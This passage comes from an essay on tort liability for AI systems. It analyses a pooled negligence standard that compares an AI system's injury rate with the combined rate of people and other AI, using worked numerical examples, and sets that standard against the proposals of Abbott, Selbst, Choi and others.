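Counting crashed vehicles per mile, as Waymo does, avoids the problem because that rate stays at one per million miles throughout. Analysts could instead divide the number of injured people in each crash by the number of vehicles involved, but that would give more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. They also lack the data for this, because the federal reports on automated cars record the worst injury in a crash, not the number of people hurt.

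AI agents that deal with one another could create the same artefact. Suppose an analyst counts each harmful contract once but counts the negotiation once for each AI agent that took part. The number of harmful contracts per counted negotiation would then fall as more contracts had an AI agent on both sides.

### An unchanged system that begins to fail

With two AI systems, whether one meets the pooled standard can depend on what the other does. Suppose people injure others at a rate of 1, system A at 0.4 and system B at 0.8.

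| | Injury rate | Share at first | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 90% | 10% |
| System A | 0.4 | 5% | 60% |
| System B | 0.8 | 5% | 30% |
| **Combined rate** | | **0.96** | **0.58** |
| B's rate divided by the combined rate | | 0.83 | 1.38 |

B passes comfortably at first but later fails by a wide margin, although its injury rate has not changed and is still 20% lower than that of human workers. If A always has twice B's share of the activity, B starts to fail once the two systems together do more than about 43% of it.

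If B causes 80 injuries a year and each costs $100,000, its developer's annual bill jumps from nothing to $8 million when the combined rate drops below B's. The developer could not predict this from B's own record, because the change comes from A's sales.

Diamantis could reply that the rule is working as intended, since a system that was good enough when the alternative was a person may not be once a system twice as safe is widely available. This is reasonable, and courts take a similar view of manufacturers that ignore safety devices their competitors have adopted. But a late entrant would face a much harder test than A did. Suppose A does 95% of the work, people do 2%, and a new system with a rate of 0.45 does the other 3%. The combined rate is about 0.41, so the newcomer pays for every injury it causes, while A, which entered when the combined rate was close to 1, pays for none. A strict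 standard may therefore protect the market leader from competition.

The result also depends on what counts as one system. Waymo's published safety figures mostly combine all its software releases, because splitting the miles among them would weaken the statistics. A court that accepted a combined record could overlook a new release that was more dangerous than earlier ones. If the court judged each release separately, it might have to wait years for enough injury data to reach a verdict.

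### Does the rule admit all and only the systems that improve safety?

The claim that firms would release "all and only" beneficial algorithms is true when a new system takes work from every existing actor in proportion to that actor's share and the total amount of activity stays the same. The system then replaces average work, so injuries fall if its injury rate is below the combined rate, which is the threshold in Diamantis's rule, and rise if it is above.

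In practice, a new system may take its work mainly from one kind of actor. In the example's later market, B fails the standard. If its developer withdraws it and A takes over all its work, the combined rate falls from 0.58 to 0.46, and the standard has prevented injuries. If people take the work back instead, the rate rises to 0.64. Withdrawing B does harm whenever people take over more than two-thirds of its work. The standard can therefore force a system out of the market even though it was improving safety, which contradicts the "all".

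The standard can also pass a system that raises the overall rate. Suppose a third system, with a rate of 0.9, enters the early market, where the combined rate is 0.96. It passes because its rate is lower. If it is cheap and wins four-fifths of A's customers, the overall rate rises to 0.98. The new system still passes, because it is safer than the people who do most of the work, even though it replaced a safer system. A rate per task also does not count any extra activity the system causes.

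Random variation in injury counts causes further mistakes. If the combined rate allows 100 injuries a year for a system's volume of work, a system that averages 90 has about one chance in seven of exceeding 100 in a given year. One that averages 110 has nearly one chance in five of staying within the limit. A court could require a statistically significant excess before finding negligence, but then more of the dangerous systems would escape liability, especially small ones with few recorded injuries.

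Liability also makes firms pay damages without forbidding them to release a system. A firm may release a system that fails the test if its profits exceed the damages, and may shelve one that passes if it earns too little. Diamantis claims only that the rule gives firms an incentive. That incentive is a good one for a single new kind of AI that mostly replaces people. In a market with several systems, a regulator who wants to know whether a release will reduce injuries has to find out which people or AI systems it will replace.

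### Human-only, AI-only and pooled standards

The same two systems show how the pooled standard differs from simpler standards. Each standard's limit in the table is the average rate of the actors it includes.

| Standard | Limit at first | Limit later | Passes at first | Passes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 1.00 | 1.00 | A and B | A and B |
| AI-only | 0.60 | 0.53 | A | A |
| Pooled | 0.96 | 0.58 | A and B | A |

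The human-only standard is the most predictable because a developer knows in advance what its system has to achieve, and a competitor's safer system cannot make a lawful product negligent. Rane would hold a model to the law's standard for a reasonable person, and Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. Under this standard, however, B would always pass, no matter how many people it injured who would have been safe with A. The standard also requires current data on human performance, which become scarce when people do only a tenth of the work.

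An AI-only standard would reject B from the start, when people still did nine-tenths of the work and injured others more often than B did. It is also useless when there is only one system, because that system's rate always equals the average. And a dangerous system can pass if the others are worse. Suppose two AI systems do equal shares of the work and have injury rates of 1.5 and 2, compared with 1 for people. Their average is 1.75, so the first passes. If people do 90% of the work, the limit under a pooled standard is 1.075 and both systems fail, which is the pooled standard's clearest advantage over an AI-only one.

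That protection fades as people leave the activity. Suppose a cheap system with a rate of 1.5 takes over 60% of the work and people do the rest. The combined rate rises to 1.3, and another system with a rate of 1.2 would now pass, although it injures people more often than human workers do. Damages might limit the cheap system's spread, but not if the savings in wages exceed the damages paid, or if most victims never discover what caused their injuries. The standard would then become laxer over time, the opposite of what Diamantis expects.

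A frozen human baseline would prevent this. The limit could be the combined rate or the last reliable human rate, whichever is lower. In the cheap-system example the limit would stay at 1, and in the example with A and B it would still fall to 0.58. Systems would still be under pressure to improve, and none would pass merely because worse ones had become common. The human rate would still need updating when the work changes.

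### Holding people to AI's standard

Diamantis applies the pooled standard to algorithms, while people still face the ordinary human standard. In the later market, B's developer is therefore liable for B's rate of 0.8, even though a person doing the same work has a rate of 1. If this shifts work from B to people, more people will get hurt.

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott would hold people and machines to the same standard by judging people against machines. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes that suppliers, who are probably strictly liable for their machines under current law, be liable only for negligence if they can show that the machine was safer than a reasonable person. This would reward companies for automating dangerous work. Once computers become safer than people, courts would hold people to the computers' standard as well. *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott, 2020) adds the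 condition that automation must be practicable.

Abbott's test also differs from Diamantis's in that it examines the machine's act. In InnovationAus' *A reasonable robot in the eyes of the law*, Abbott gives the example of an AI that runs a red light without a good reason. If a reasonable person would not have done so, the AI is liable, and nobody has to work out what went wrong inside it. Under Diamantis's rule, someone injured by that car would receive nothing if the fleet's overall rate was low enough. Conversely, if a car with a poor overall record caused an accident that no driver could have avoided, Diamantis would hold its maker liable, but Abbott presumably would not.

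Holding people to a machine's standard can require the impossible of them. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. An alert person who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 33 metres to stop, while a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 17. If the computer sets the standard, a human driver who hits the child is negligent despite doing everything a person could.

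Andrew Selbst, another legal scholar, raised this problem for people who operate automated systems. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?*, he wrote that a standard of care higher than people can meet "will place liability on human operators", even where an average person could not have prevented the danger. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over.

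Abbott's condition about practicable automation offers a partial answer. The driver could not have braked sooner but could have taken a robotaxi, so the fault would lie in choosing to drive. The English case of the learner driver also provides some precedent for a standard that the defendant cannot meet. But most drivers could meet that standard, while no human driver could meet the computer's. In effect, Abbott would make people strictly liable for many of the accidents they cause while driving.

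That may be fair to the child, who is equally hurt whoever was driving. It would be harsh on someone who lives where no robotaxi operates or who cannot afford one, so much depends on what "practicable" means. In medicine, the idea may work better as a duty to consult a system. A doctor cannot become as accurate as a better diagnostic tool by trying harder, but can usually use it for a second opinion.

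### The developer's care or the system's record

Both proposals judge what a system does. A more basic objection is that negligence concerns how careful people were, and a system's injury rate is at best indirect evidence of that. Bryan Choi, who studies law and software, argues in Lawfare that the virtue of negligence is that it puts the conduct of the people who "build and hype the technology" under legal scrutiny. For Choi, the relevant question is what a reasonable AI developer would have done. Like Rane, he distinguishes reasonable care from usual behaviour, and a pooled rate, as an average, describes only usual behaviour.

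A developer could test its system for a year, fix every fault it finds and still have an injury rate 5% above the pool's. Another could skip most of the tests and, by luck, have a rate 10% below the pool's. Diamantis's rule would make the careful developer pay for every injury and the careless one for none.

An injury rate reflects the choices of users, and sometimes of strangers, as well as the developer's. If a careless clinic ignores a diagnostic tool's warnings, the tool's injury rate may rise even though its developer did nothing wrong. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) focuses on the people who rely on these systems and discusses, in part, how statistical facts relate to individual responsibility.

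Defenders of an output test can reasonably answer that courts would find it hard to judge whether a developer's training methods were careful, especially when experts disagree about good practice. Abbott argues that a test based on activity would be simpler to administer than one based on design. A low injury rate based on thousands of independent injuries is also unlikely to be luck. And Diamantis's aim is to make people safer overall. If the careless developer's system injures fewer people, discouraging its use would lead to more deaths.

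This answer is much weaker for shared faults, which can stay out of a system's record until they affect many users at once. The tests that the careless developer skipped might have caught them. For the worst risks there may be no useful record, since the first event could be a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that lawsuits are not enough for frontier AI, and calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts given the power to investigate, evaluate and reduce the risks of AI development.

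Mixed activity also may not require a new standard. Talley (2019) modelled roads shared by human and algorithmic drivers, where safety depends on the precautions both take, and found that several familiar negligence rules could handle their interactions efficiently. But Talley expected a smooth transition to require substantial legal reform in some states and a more general rethinking of fault.

A court could use the pooled rate as evidence without letting it decide the case, much as courts often treat compliance with an industry standard. If a system's rate were well above the pooled rate, the developer would have to explain how it had tested the system. A rate below the pooled rate would count in the developer's favour, but an injured person could still show that the developer had ignored a known fault. For example, the family of someone killed by a malfunctioning car would have a claim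 if the manufacturer had known about the defect, no matter how good the record of its other cars was.
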